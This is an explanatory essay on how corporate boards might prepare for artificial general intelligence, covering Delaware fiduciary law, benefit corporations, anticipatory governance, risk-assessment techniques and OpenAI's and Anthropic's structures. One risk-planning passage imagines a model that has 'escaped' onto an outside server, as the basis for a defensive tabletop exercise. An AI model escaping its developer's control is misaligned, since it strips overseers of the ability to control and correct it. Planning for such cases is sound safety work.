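# Preparing corporate governance for artificial general intelligence: the ethical frameworks proposed, how companies have tried them, and the objections

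## What artificial general intelligence would change for a company's board

Corporate governance is the set of rules and bodies that determine who directs a company, for whose benefit, and who can overrule or remove them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the intellectual or economically valuable work people do, at least as well as they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known companies trying to build AGI or something close to it, and many more companies would use it. Nobody knows what form AGI will take or when it will come. Lawyers, philosophers and the developers themselves disagree about whether the ordinary rules for running a company would still work, and about what a board should do beforehand.

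### What a board does, and for whom

Company law varies by country and, in the United States, by state. Delaware's law matters most here because most large American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are incorporated there. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the company's business or supervises the people who manage it. In practice, the board hires and fires the chief executive, approves long-term plans and leaves daily operations to managers. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director at any time without giving a reason.

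A company can make removal harder. It may divide its board into three classes and put one class up for election each year. Shareholders can then usually dismiss a director in mid-term only for cause, so a new majority owner needs two annual meetings to win control of the board. A company may also give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, whom only the holders of that class can then remove without cause. (Anthropic has used this kind of arrangement to let a trust with no financial interest in the company choose directors.)

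Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for the company and its shareholders. *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website, describes two of them. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to profit at the company's expense or to break the law for the sake of profit. It also requires them to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has compliance policies and that senior managers follow them. The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide and to read critically what managers give them. Under the "business judgment rule", a court will not second-guess a decision that directors without a conflict of interest made carefully and in good faith, however badly it turned out, and it will find a breach of the duty of care only for gross negligence. A board that approved a disastrous AI product after reading the reports and taking advice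 would therefore probably not be liable, but a board that made no effort to find out whether the product was legal might be.

An ordinary company may treat its workers and neighbours well, but its directors should be able to explain how this eventually benefits shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names one or more public benefits. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefits.

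The form clearly permits directors to put safety ahead of profit, but it does much less to make them do so. Directors satisfy their balancing duty if their decision is informed, free of conflicts of interest and not so poor that nobody of sound judgment would approve it. They owe no duty to the people whom the benefit is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. In a private company worth $100 billion, the threshold is a stake of $2 billion. The board must also report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years, but it need not publish the report unless the company's charter or bylaws require it.

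### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains the most quoted definition of artificial general intelligence, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI put less weight on the term in principles it published in 2026, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026). A board could in principle measure a system against an economic definition. The drawback is that a system creates economic value only once somebody uses it, and a company may hold back a capable system for legal or ethical reasons.

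Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, made that objection and proposed a graded scale instead of a single threshold. On their scale, an "Emerging" AGI does as well as an unskilled person, or somewhat better, on most non-physical tasks. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th and "Virtuoso" the 99th, while "Superhuman" means better than everyone. The rating depends on performance across most tasks, so a system can be superhuman at some and still rank low overall. They judge that most older definitions of AGI correspond to Competent, while OpenAI's is closer to Virtuoso.

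Surveys of AI researchers often ask when machines will be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The answers depend heavily on the wording. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median date moved by more than 69 years when a survey asked about "full automation of labor" instead.

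A company needs to settle what AGI means if any of its contracts, charters or safety policies depend on the term. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outdo a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of the five families of definition it considers, the claim held under one, based on task performance, and failed under three. The result under the fifth, the economic family, was undetermined without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, so the tally is more an illustration than a measurement. Still, whoever sets the definition also determines when a company can announce that AGI has arrived, and so when any right or duty that depends on the announcement takes effect. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell,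 Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes tracking ten separate cognitive faculties, on the ground that the present ambiguity hinders responsible governance.

Whatever the label, AI could do a lot by late 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind study, gives several examples. AI systems had proved that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. They had also proposed a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups, and written it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. They had translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and had found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand security flaws in the core of the Linux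 operating system. Such work was still expensive, and the study accepts that many kinds of mental work may still need people, but it predicts that the expense will fall quickly. If the computing cost of a fixed task drops to a quarter each year, which the study calls a conservative estimate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

### Developers and adopters

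Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that people often conflate when they talk about "AGI arriving": a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then companies put it into products and daily work; then it affects productivity, jobs or national security. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, faces its hardest decisions at the first stage, when few outsiders know what it has. An adopting company, which uses advanced AI but does not build the models, faces its decisions later. It can compare suppliers, wait, and learn from other companies' accidents, but it has to trust much of what the developer tells it about the model. How long adopters have is uncertain. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide gains, whereas ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months.

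### Five assumptions under strain

Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, argues that American company law dates from a time when most corporations were small, local and devoted to one explicit purpose, and that it fits AI laboratories badly. His evidence is mainly about enforcement. The attorneys general of two states had the power to decide what happened to OpenAI's structure, and he thinks they lack the resources to police such companies. But AGI would also strain company law's assumptions about the business itself.

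Insurance for the harm a company causes usually depends on accidents being limited in size and separate enough from other companies' accidents for an insurer to price them. Insurers have started to doubt that this holds for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for general liability policies. According to the law firm Fenwick, it removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported that by July more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use such exclusions. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reported that WR Berkley had proposed wording that would exclude any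 claim from any use of AI. The filings show that insurers do not want the risk on standard terms, though somebody may still sell cover at a price. This is already a practical problem for a hardware retailer whose AI assistant tells customers how to wire a socket. When its policy comes up for renewal with the exclusion, the board has to buy separate cover, carry the risk itself or switch the assistant off.

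A company must use its own money to pay for damage its insurance doesn't cover. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so if the damage exceeds what the company can pay, the victims or taxpayers bear the rest. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for a federal backstop for such losses when an AI catastrophe strikes many policyholders at once. Its model is the Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents, in which private insurance pays first and a pool funded by reactor operators pays next. Suppose a frontier developer's board must decide whether to release a model that can find and exploit software flaws at scale, and the worst plausible misuse would cost several times what the company is worth. The shareholders would keep all of the gain but bear only part of the loss, and the board's duty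 to shareholders does nothing to correct that imbalance.

Company law also relies heavily on correcting bad decisions after they are made. Shareholders can vote out a bad board, and the new one can drop a product or sell a division. But if a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a new board can't undo that decision, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep and copy them.

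The Delaware Code protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and carefully chosen experts, which makes sense if one of those people knows how the product behaves. But engineers train an AI model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line, and they learn what it can do largely by testing it. Sarma and colleagues warn that the capabilities of most concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory, and that models often outgrow leading benchmarks within two years. A board may therefore have to approve or refuse a release based on a safety report whose writers cannot tell whether their tests would have caught a dangerous ability. The directors could fully meet their duty of care without knowing whether the model is dangerous.

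Last, corporate law was written for companies whose work is done by people. The Delaware Code requires directors to be human beings, and the means of keeping a company honest (duties, dismissal, prosecution) also act on humans. An insurer's board that considers handing its claims department to AI agents must therefore weigh more than the savings, including which person answers for a wrongly refused claim and how that person could review thousands of claims a day. The company would also lose clerks who can refuse an improper instruction or report it, a safeguard that no statute mentions. The AI agents might also refuse, depending on how their developer trained them.

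These strains would be milder if AI turned out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than the internet's and slow enough for institutions to adjust. Genewein and colleagues leave that possibility open. The insurance exclusions, though, concern systems that companies use now.

### The Collingridge dilemma

A board that wants to prepare has a problem of timing, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life people can change it easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, 1996, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*). Collingridge's example was the car, whose design was still easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have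 foreseen the smog. Other technologies come to depend on an established one, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups of people with an interest in keeping it do too. A company that tries out an AI system in one office can easily cancel it. Three years later, when the old staff have left and the company has rebuilt every process around the system, cancelling it is a project for the whole firm.

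Collingridge thought trying to improve prediction was hopeless, and advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes can be found quickly and cost little to fix. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument, which includes advice to keep several technical options open and avoid depending on a few very large units. For a company adopting artificial general intelligence, that might mean contracting with two model suppliers and keeping a few employees who can still do the job by hand.

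Croy objects that such flexibility costs money, and that a board cannot tell how much to buy without predicting how bad its mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can do. When time is short, as in a race to market, the less flexible course may be the reasonable one. This counts against a rule that every decision should be easy to correct, but Croy advises only keeping some correctable options among those under development. A board also usually knows something about its decisions in advance. It may have no idea what people will do with published model weights, but it knows for certain that it cannot get them back. Collingridge himself held that one can judge a system's flexibility from the system alone, without forecasting what will happen to it.

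People have proposed five ways to prepare a company under these conditions. The first is to regularly explore several possible futures of the technology while the company can still change course. The second is to write a mission above profit into the company's legal form and give someone whom investors did not choose the power to defend it. The third, which is more technical, is to set risk limits in advance, so that a model which reaches a stated level of ability triggers stated safeguards or a halt. The fourth is to make directors answer to the people the company affects as well as to its owners. The fifth is to rely on directors' existing duties under ordinary company law, enforced by courts and investors, which defenders of that law consider a better guide than the other four.

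## Foresight as a duty: anticipatory governance and responsible innovation

Supporters of anticipatory governance agree with Collingridge that nobody can reliably predict a technology's harms, but they believe that anyone who brings a powerful technology into the world has a duty to explore several possible futures and build the capacity to act on them in time. They also doubt that his remedy, making choices that are easy to correct, is enough. De Jong (2025) points out in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* that engineers can leave room for later changes only if they have some idea of what might need changing. Flexible design also cannot prevent every harm. A large quantum computer, for example, could break today's encryption even if its makers had designed it to be easy to change.

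### The duty to think ahead

The political scientist David Guston, in *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* (2012), argues for this duty through a disagreement between two chemists, Frederick Soddy and Ernest Rutherford. Early in the twentieth century they worked out that radioactive decay releases millions of times more energy than any chemical reaction. Soddy did not know how to release that energy deliberately, but he lectured and wrote for the public about what it could do. By 1915, after reading H. G. Wells's novel about atomic war and watching chemists use a fertiliser process to make explosives, he had come to fear that energy. He said scientists had a "duty" to think such things out for themselves.

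Michael Polanyi disagreed, arguing in a 1962 essay that nobody should try to guide science because nobody can foresee where it will lead. His example was a BBC programme in January 1945, when a caller asked him and Bertrand Russell what technical use Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded only a few months later.

Guston replies that people can prepare without predicting. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and wanted to keep it secret, because he had read Wells and knew what it might mean. Guston credits Soddy with discussing a serious possibility in public, and imagining several outcomes, while still unsure. He does not claim that Soddy's foresight proves prediction possible, since physics might easily have turned out differently.

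Guston picked this case with hindsight. Scientists have also feared many things that never happened, and a duty to act on every such fear would stop a great deal of research. Soddy gave up his science, lost his credibility and persuaded almost nobody, and Guston thinks it would be too much to ask other scientists to follow his example. That seems a good reason to give the job of looking ahead to an organisation, which can pay people to do it and require somebody to listen to them.

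Guston was writing about scientists and public research. The case for extending the duty to a company building AGI is that the company sees what its models can do before outsiders do, decides when to release them, and earns money from that decision. The people who may get hurt can't look ahead for themselves because they don't know what the company has. A company that adopts the model knows less about it but more about the customers and staff it will affect.

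### Foresight, engagement and integration

Guston (2010), in *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, defines anticipatory governance as a capacity, spread throughout society, to manage new technologies "while such management is still possible". He also wants people to notice the options between going ahead with a technology and banning it, such as licences, liability rules, testing regimes and codes of conduct. A board deciding whether to release a new model could likewise supply it to only a few customers, or wait until someone outside the company has tested it.

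Guston developed the idea of anticipatory governance at a nanotechnology centre that the US National Science Foundation funded with $6.2 million from 2005. As part of its "foresight" work, the centre's staff produced several plausible futures for people to discuss. In one workshop, they and researchers from a laboratory imagined futures for a table-top device that would scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before a patient felt ill. The laboratory changed the focus of its research afterwards. A firm that copied this approach would hold the workshop while engineers could still alter the product, and would include some futures that were embarrassing to the firm.

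"Engagement" is a two-way exchange with the public. In spring 2008 the centre brought citizens together at six sites across the United States to consider using nanotechnology to enhance human abilities. Guston concluded that ordinary people can judge a technology sensibly while it is still emerging, though he accepted that concerns about the forum's online component and its demands on participants were reasonable. An AI company might ask call-centre workers about a product that could replace them before promising it to their employer.

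"Integration" means that social scientists work alongside engineers. The centre trained ten doctoral students for twenty studies in laboratories in North America, Europe and East Asia, where the students discussed the researchers' choices with them as the work went on. Guston reports that the researchers became more aware of those choices and changed some of their practices. The corporate equivalent is an ethicist who works with the engineering team from the start instead of only reviewing the finished product.

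Guston holds that these activities have to inform one another. The public can debate possible futures only after someone has described them, and engineers need to hear what the public values in order to respect it. A company that shares its scenarios only with its directors has therefore done just part of the work.

The evidence comes from the centre that Guston directed, where conditions were easier than in a company. The work was entirely publicly funded, and the nanotechnology products then on sale showed little sign of being revolutionary, so few people had large sums at stake in its findings. Some critics also complained that anticipatory governance works so closely with scientists that it shares their hubris. *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) replies that the approach may not be a complete solution, but it lets people who had been excluded offer their own visions of the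 future. The complaint applies more strongly to a company, because any ethicists it employs depend on it for their wages.

### Responsible innovation

*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) described responsible innovation as taking care of the future through stewardship of science and innovation in the present. The framework's four dimensions are anticipation, inclusion, reflexivity and responsiveness. Anticipation and inclusion correspond roughly to Guston's foresight and engagement.

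Reflexivity means that an organisation examines its own assumptions and commitments, including those its business rests on. An obvious one for an AGI developer to examine is the belief that somebody worse will build AGI if it does not. Responsiveness means that the organisation can change direction when it learns something, which requires money, time and a person with the authority to halt work.

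In their main case, British researchers wanted to test equipment that might one day help cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere. The test would have sprayed only water, from a hose under a balloon about a kilometre up. The research council that funded the project appointed an independent panel, which accepted the safety and legal arrangements but wanted the team to think harder about the technology's eventual uses and to find out what the public thought. The council postponed the test, and in 2012 the researchers cancelled it, partly because of a dispute over a patent application.

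An ordinary safety review would have approved the test because the water was harmless, but the panel worried about where the test might lead. The panel could influence the project because the council controlled the money. A company's foresight team has no such power over a product unless the board grants it.

### Versions for AI

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has adapted these ideas to AI. In *Steering AI's Future*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) describe five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence (gathering and analysing information for long-term decisions), stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international co-operation. They write mainly for governments, but they expect businesses to carry out due diligence along the whole AI value chain. A company adopting AI would look into its supplier's practices, and a developer would look into how its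 customers use the model.

They set a strict standard for engagement, again meant for public bodies. An organisation should consult people only if their answers can still influence the decision, leaders intend to consider those answers, and the budget and timetable allow for it. A developer that invites comments after fixing a launch date would not meet the first condition.

In *Anticipation Is More Than Prediction*, Katzman, Dillahunt and Green (2025) write for the people who build AI. They complain that computer scientists often mention possible harms but rarely do anything about them. Their process, P-FAGE, has four steps: planning, foresight, action and governance, and evaluation. Their hypothetical example is a chatbot that the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers to veterans waiting to see a mental health counsellor.

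In the planning step, the department decides whom to involve, which system to examine, which kinds of outcome to look for, which methods to use and how it will respond. These decisions determine what it can later foresee. If transgender veterans take part, they may notice that the chatbot handles some subjects badly. If the department studies the whole counselling service and not only the software, it may realise that managers could cite heavy chatbot use as a reason to cut appointments with human counsellors. It can then commit in advance to limits on using the chatbot to save money, and settle what happens when a veteran is in danger, for instance whether to call the police or someone the veteran has chosen.

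In the evaluation step, Katzman and colleagues prefer to judge the record of the exercise (how people did it, what they wrote down and what they did in response) rather than whether the forecasts came true. If the department foresees the cuts and prevents them, the process has succeeded even though the forecast turned out wrong. This approach is sensible, though it lets a company take credit for preventing harms that would never have happened.

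Katzman and colleagues would also give the record legal weight. If an AI tool caused harm and its developers had skipped a step or done it badly, policymakers would hold them liable for failing to deal with reasonably foreseeable harms. This goes well beyond Delaware's duty of care. Katzman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out standards for a good enough process. They also expect firms that put shareholders first to resist spending the time and money, so they want liability or other material incentives.

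De Jong is more concerned with timing. She proposes a scale of "ethics readiness", meaning how far a technology is ready for detailed ethical scrutiny, to match the "technology readiness levels" that NASA developed. The European Commission's version of NASA's scale runs from basic research at level 1 to a product on the market at level 9. At levels 1 to 3, nobody knows whether or how the technology will work, so she recommends "meaning-oriented" ethics, which examines the visions and promises people attach to it now. "Outcomes-oriented" ethics, which assesses consequences, becomes useful at levels 4 to 6 and matters most from level 7. Her scale is partly an answer to the philosopher Alfred Nordmann, who objects that ethicists treat hypothetical problems as if they were actual. Seth Lazar, another philosopher, defends work that looks further ahead.

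Meaning-oriented ethics would begin with the definition of AGI. OpenAI's Charter defines it by "economically valuable work". One might ask why this definition leaves out a parent's unpaid care for a child, and who gains if investors and governments adopt it. De Jong distinguishes the "impact-makers" who shape such visions from the "impact-takers" who live with the results. *Decolonial AI* (2020) similarly argues for foresight that reveals the power relations behind a system.

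It isn't clear where AGI belongs on de Jong's scale. Today's assistants are at level 9, while AGI, on the stricter definitions, is still a plan. A developer may also skip several levels, because a training run meant to improve a product can produce an ability nobody intended. A board would probably need both kinds of ethics at the same time. De Jong allows that some possible impacts may be so vast that even unlikely ones deserve early attention.

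### Methods a company can use

According to *Researching the future*, a study of human genome editing, companies and militaries have long used scenario planning to manage uncertainty. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, explain how a developer could use it to assess catastrophic risks. The participants pick a few driving forces, combine them in every consistent way and write a story about how each combination might come about. They then discuss the risks in each story, followed by their responses. With two forces, such as whether the strongest models are open to everyone and whether governments regulate them strictly, a board gets four scenarios. Koessler and Schuett recommend covering periods from a few months to several years.

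They acknowledge that there is little evidence that the scenarios people write come true, and that the method has no rule for choosing which forces to consider, so the result depends heavily on who takes part. The method is useful because directors consider several futures instead of planning for the one they expect.

Koessler and Schuett drew on finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories to find more than a hundred techniques for assessing risk, and selected ten. A developer might fear, for example, that someone will steal the weights of its best model.

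- To find the causes, its staff could draw a fishbone diagram, with the theft as the head and a bone each for people, equipment, procedures and so on. They keep asking "how might that occur?" until they reach, say, a former contractor's account that nobody closed. A typology or taxonomy of known risks would help them to spot what they had missed.
- A Delphi exercise would collect experts' forecasts, anonymously if need be, of how likely a theft is. Cross-impact analysis would ask how that likelihood changes if a rival publishes a similar model. A causal map would show interactions that a fishbone diagram leaves out, such as two developers who each cut corners on security because the other does.
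- A bow tie diagram puts the theft in the middle, with the causes and the measures to prevent it on one side, and the consequences and the measures to limit them on the other. System-theoretic process analysis then looks for ways in which a measure could be in place and still fail, like an alarm that goes off so often that the guards ignore it.
- Finally, a risk matrix compares the theft with other risks by likelihood and severity, and a checklist guides routine decisions such as whether to give a contractor access.

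Koessler and Schuett most strongly recommended typologies, the Delphi technique and risk matrices. They left out techniques for making people perform routine tasks reliably, because in 2023 no routine task at an AGI company seemed able to cause a catastrophe. They said companies should reconsider these techniques if employees began overseeing a dangerous AI system. A developer whose staff supervise agents that can find hundreds of security flaws should probably reconsider them now.

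None of these techniques replaces tests of the model itself, and Koessler and Schuett add that a company needs procedures to ensure that the results affect its decisions. In an earlier survey of 51 experts from AGI companies, universities and civil society, 98 percent agreed that developers should assess risks before deploying a model, and 94 percent agreed that they should do so before training one.

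Koessler and Schuett suggest imagining that someone has leaked a model, that tests reveal it knows a worrying amount about its own situation, or that it has "escaped" onto the internet, and then writing a response plan. A company can rehearse such a plan in a tabletop exercise, where the people who would carry it out sit down together and a facilitator tells them what is happening, hour by hour. For example, it is Friday evening, and an unreleased model seems to be running on a server that the company does not own. The participants have to work out who may shut down the company's own computers, at a cost of millions, who calls the government, and what to do if the chief executive is on a plane. An afternoon's exercise can show that two managers each thought the other had the authority, but it can't show whether the company has imagined the right emergency.

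Scenarios can also provide early warnings. If events keep matching one scenario, the company may be heading into it. The OECD distinguishes "sentinel" monitoring, which scans news and research for weak signals, from "real-time" monitoring of events as they unfold. Its AI Incidents Monitor does both, using machine learning to classify incidents reported in the world's media. Perset and colleagues concede that a record based on press reports is probably incomplete and perhaps unrepresentative. Near misses inside companies are an obvious gap, so a firm would need to keep its own log of them. Developers could also use the ten cognitive faculties that Burnell and colleagues want to track as indicators. A developer that ties an indicator to a fixed safeguard or a halt has created a capability threshold.

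Adopters may have the more basic problem of finding out where they use AI. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (Verma and Williams, 2025) describes an industry in which engineers increasingly use generative AI for analysis and technical reports, but nobody documents this use well. Ontario Power Generation has developed its own assistant, ChatOPG, with Microsoft. Verma and Williams call for declarations of AI use across every aspect of nuclear work. They worry about slow effects like those at Fukushima, where engineers decided the height of the seawall and the position of the emergency generators before construction began, and those decisions made the accident worse decades later.

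Verma and Williams also note that some people adopt anticipatory governance to reduce risk, some to let the public help design the future, and others to question the futures that experts take for granted. A company is most likely to want to reduce risk. Verma and Williams think the nuclear sector most needs the other two approaches, because they believe a vision of plants with no human safety staff is almost certainly driving the sector's use of AI. In several earlier cases, including self-driving cars and solar geoengineering, organisers held one-off public consultations and never built the rest of the anticipatory governance system.

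### Foresight inside Google

Google has tried more of this in public than most companies. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) studied artificial agents that plan and carry out actions for a user in line with the user's expectations. Most of the 57 authors worked at Google DeepMind or Google Research, and the others included several philosophers and other academics from outside Google. They called their method "sociotechnical speculative ethics", speculative because they considered assistants more capable than any then available, and sociotechnical because they looked at users, companies and institutions as well as the software.

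They covered 16 clusters of questions, working outwards from the technology to the individual user and then to society. Some of the problems would not show up in a test of one model with one user. For example, a person might come to depend on an assistant emotionally, or people without an assistant might fall behind those with one. Assistants acting for different people might also fail to coordinate and leave everyone worse off. The authors concluded that developers' tests focused too much on the model alone, and called for studies of how people and assistants interact and of the effects on society.

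This is a serious piece of foresight, and probably the fullest that a frontier developer had published by then. But it wasn't especially early, since by its authors' own account the first advanced assistants, including Google's Gemini models, had appeared in the second half of 2023. As a research paper, it also wasn't binding, so its recommendations depended on whether the people in charge of products chose to follow them. Google DeepMind has continued to publish such work, most recently Genewein and colleagues' study of what might follow AGI.

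Several of the same people had earlier tried to reach product teams directly. Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination*, described workshops in which facilitators help engineering and product teams notice the ethical questions in their own work, deliberate about them and decide what to do. Over two years they held more than 50 workshops across Google. They presented the method as a complement to company principles, ethics reviews and compliance checks, which tend to reach engineers from above. Judging by the number of workshops, busy teams seem willing to make time for ethics. A harder test is whether a team then delays or drops a profitable feature, which it can't decide alone if somebody else sets the launch date.

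Google researchers also built Farsight, a tool that helps developers foresee the risks of generative AI. Katzman and colleagues report that its users wanted it to suggest remedies too. The engineers seem to have been asking for the step that Katzman and colleagues accuse their profession of leaving out.

### An invented example

The following company and its figures are invented. It does bookkeeping and payroll for thousands of small businesses, and AI systems already handle a third of the payrolls. Its board considers three scenarios for the next five years.

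In the "gradual" scenario (which the directors consider about 45 percent likely), AI keeps improving, but clients and tax authorities still want a person to answer for the accounts. In the "rapid" scenario (35 percent), AI does all bookkeeping better than the staff within three years, at a fraction of the cost, and clients can buy it themselves. In the "interrupted" scenario (20 percent), AI becomes as good as in the rapid scenario and the company rebuilds itself around it, but then the supplier or a government withdraws the system at a few days' notice. The board sorts its options by the scenarios in which they would be worthwhile, and chooses a sign that would prompt it to act on each one.

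| Action | Where it pays | Sign to begin |
|---|---|---|
| Record every AI decision, with the name of an employee who answers for it | All three | Before any AI system may move money or file a tax return unaided |
| Secure the right to take client data to another supplier | All three | The next supplier contract |
| Run the payroll by hand for one day each quarter | Buys time if AI fails or disappears | AI handles a quarter of the payrolls |
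| Fill vacancies with fixed-term staff | Buys time to see how fast AI improves | AI matches the staff's error rate in one quarterly test |
| Retrain 400 bookkeepers as business advisers | Rapid only | AI beats the staff on cost and accuracy in two tests running |
| Hire a standby team that could run every payroll | Interrupted only | The supplier or a government warns of restrictions |
| Sign a ten-year lease on a larger office | Gradual only | Three years of tests with little improvement |

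The board must decide now whether to run the quarterly drill, because AI already handles more than a quarter of the payrolls. The drill would cost $1 million a year, or $5 million in all. The directors estimate that without the drill, an interruption would cost $80 million: $30 million for the company, and $50 million for its clients and their employees, who would get their wages late. They think the drill would halve these losses, saving $40 million.

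The drill is therefore worth its cost if the chance of an interruption is more than 5/40, or 12.5 percent. The directors' guesses range from 15 to 30 percent, all above that level, so they needn't agree on a figure. This partly answers Croy's objection that a board cannot tell how much flexibility to buy without a prediction, because the board only has to judge whether the chance is above a certain level. It still has to guess the size of the losses, and if the drill would prevent only a tenth of them, the chance would need to be above 62.5 percent.

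The result also depends on whose losses the board counts. The drill would save the company itself only $15 million, so a board that ignored everyone else would approve it only if the chance were above 5/15, or about 33 percent. Every director's guess is lower than that, so they would reject the drill, but on the same forecasts they would approve it if they also counted losses to their clients' employees.

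## Putting a mission above profit: charters, benefit corporations and trusts

Company law largely lets directors decide whose losses to consider. Supporters of a binding mission think this gives the board of a company building AGI too much discretion. They want the company's legal documents to allow or require directors to put humanity's interest above investors'. Most also want a mission guardian, a person or body that investors did not choose, with the power to defend that priority.

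### The argument for a binding mission

In an invented example, a developer worth $500 billion can make a $10 billion profit by releasing a model, but there is a 1 percent chance that criminals will use the model to do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the release is a bad bargain for the world. It is still a good bargain for the shareholders, because they can lose no more than the $500 billion the company is worth, which makes their expected loss only $5 billion. The other $45 billion of expected damage falls on people who own no shares and had no say in the decision.

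On these figures, shareholders gain from the release if the chance of disaster is below 2 percent, but the world gains only if it is below 0.2 percent. Between 0.2 and 2 percent, shareholders' interests conflict with everyone else's.

The directors of an ordinary company could still refuse to release the model, and the business judgment rule would probably protect them in court. But the shareholders could replace them with a board that would release it. A developer that wants cautious directors to keep their seats therefore has to change who can remove them.

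A company could instead promise to be careful and leave its legal form alone. Such a promise is easy to keep while the company's models are weak and its investors few, but much harder once it owes billions for computers. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. A company with bills like that would find it very hard to withhold its best product for a year. The people who made the promise may also have left, and if nobody can enforce it, their successors can drop it. Rivals who expect this have little reason to slow down in return.

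Becoming a public benefit corporation solves only part of the problem, because it allows a company to be cautious but doesn't require it. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company wanted directors with the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would have effects far beyond Anthropic.

"Humanity's interest" is a vague standard. A board could invoke it to withhold a model that might help terrorists, or to release the same model because it might help to cure cancer. A binding mission therefore gives a lot of power to whoever interprets it. Supporters can answer that somebody has to make the judgement, and that it should be somebody who is not paid for taking the risk. That answer works only if whoever makes it is independent and competent.

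### OpenAI's Charter and its cap on profits

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no investors to satisfy. In its 2018 Charter, it declared that its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity. It also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any project that shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stages of AGI development would become a race that left no time for safety. The Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that the promise might take effect once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

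If every leading developer made this promise and kept it, the leader could slow down, because the others would help it instead of trying to overtake it. But OpenAI would itself judge whether a rival shared its values and how close the rival was to building AGI. Competitors easily find fault with each other's values, and the Charter named nobody who could overrule OpenAI's judgment.

By 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computers than it could expect from donors, so it set up a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees had to accept in writing that the Charter came before their returns, even if they lost their whole stake. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could own a stake in the company, and those who did could not vote when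 the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

The cap gave investors less reason to take risks, though probably not much less. They could no longer profit from returns above a hundred times their money, but a hundredfold return was still worth gambling for. The nonprofit board's control was the stronger protection. The board used it in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days.

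*The OpenAI Governance Transition* describes the capped-profit form as somewhat arcane and says it seemed to make investors nervous. Investors could not vote to remove the cap, but they could refuse to fund the next generation of computers. In April 2025, SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to put $40 billion into OpenAI, with part of the money depending on a change of structure.

### What OpenAI agreed to in 2025

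OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, examined the plans, and Delaware's review took more than a year. In October 2025 they let a revised version go ahead. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had campaigned against the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that they obtained first.

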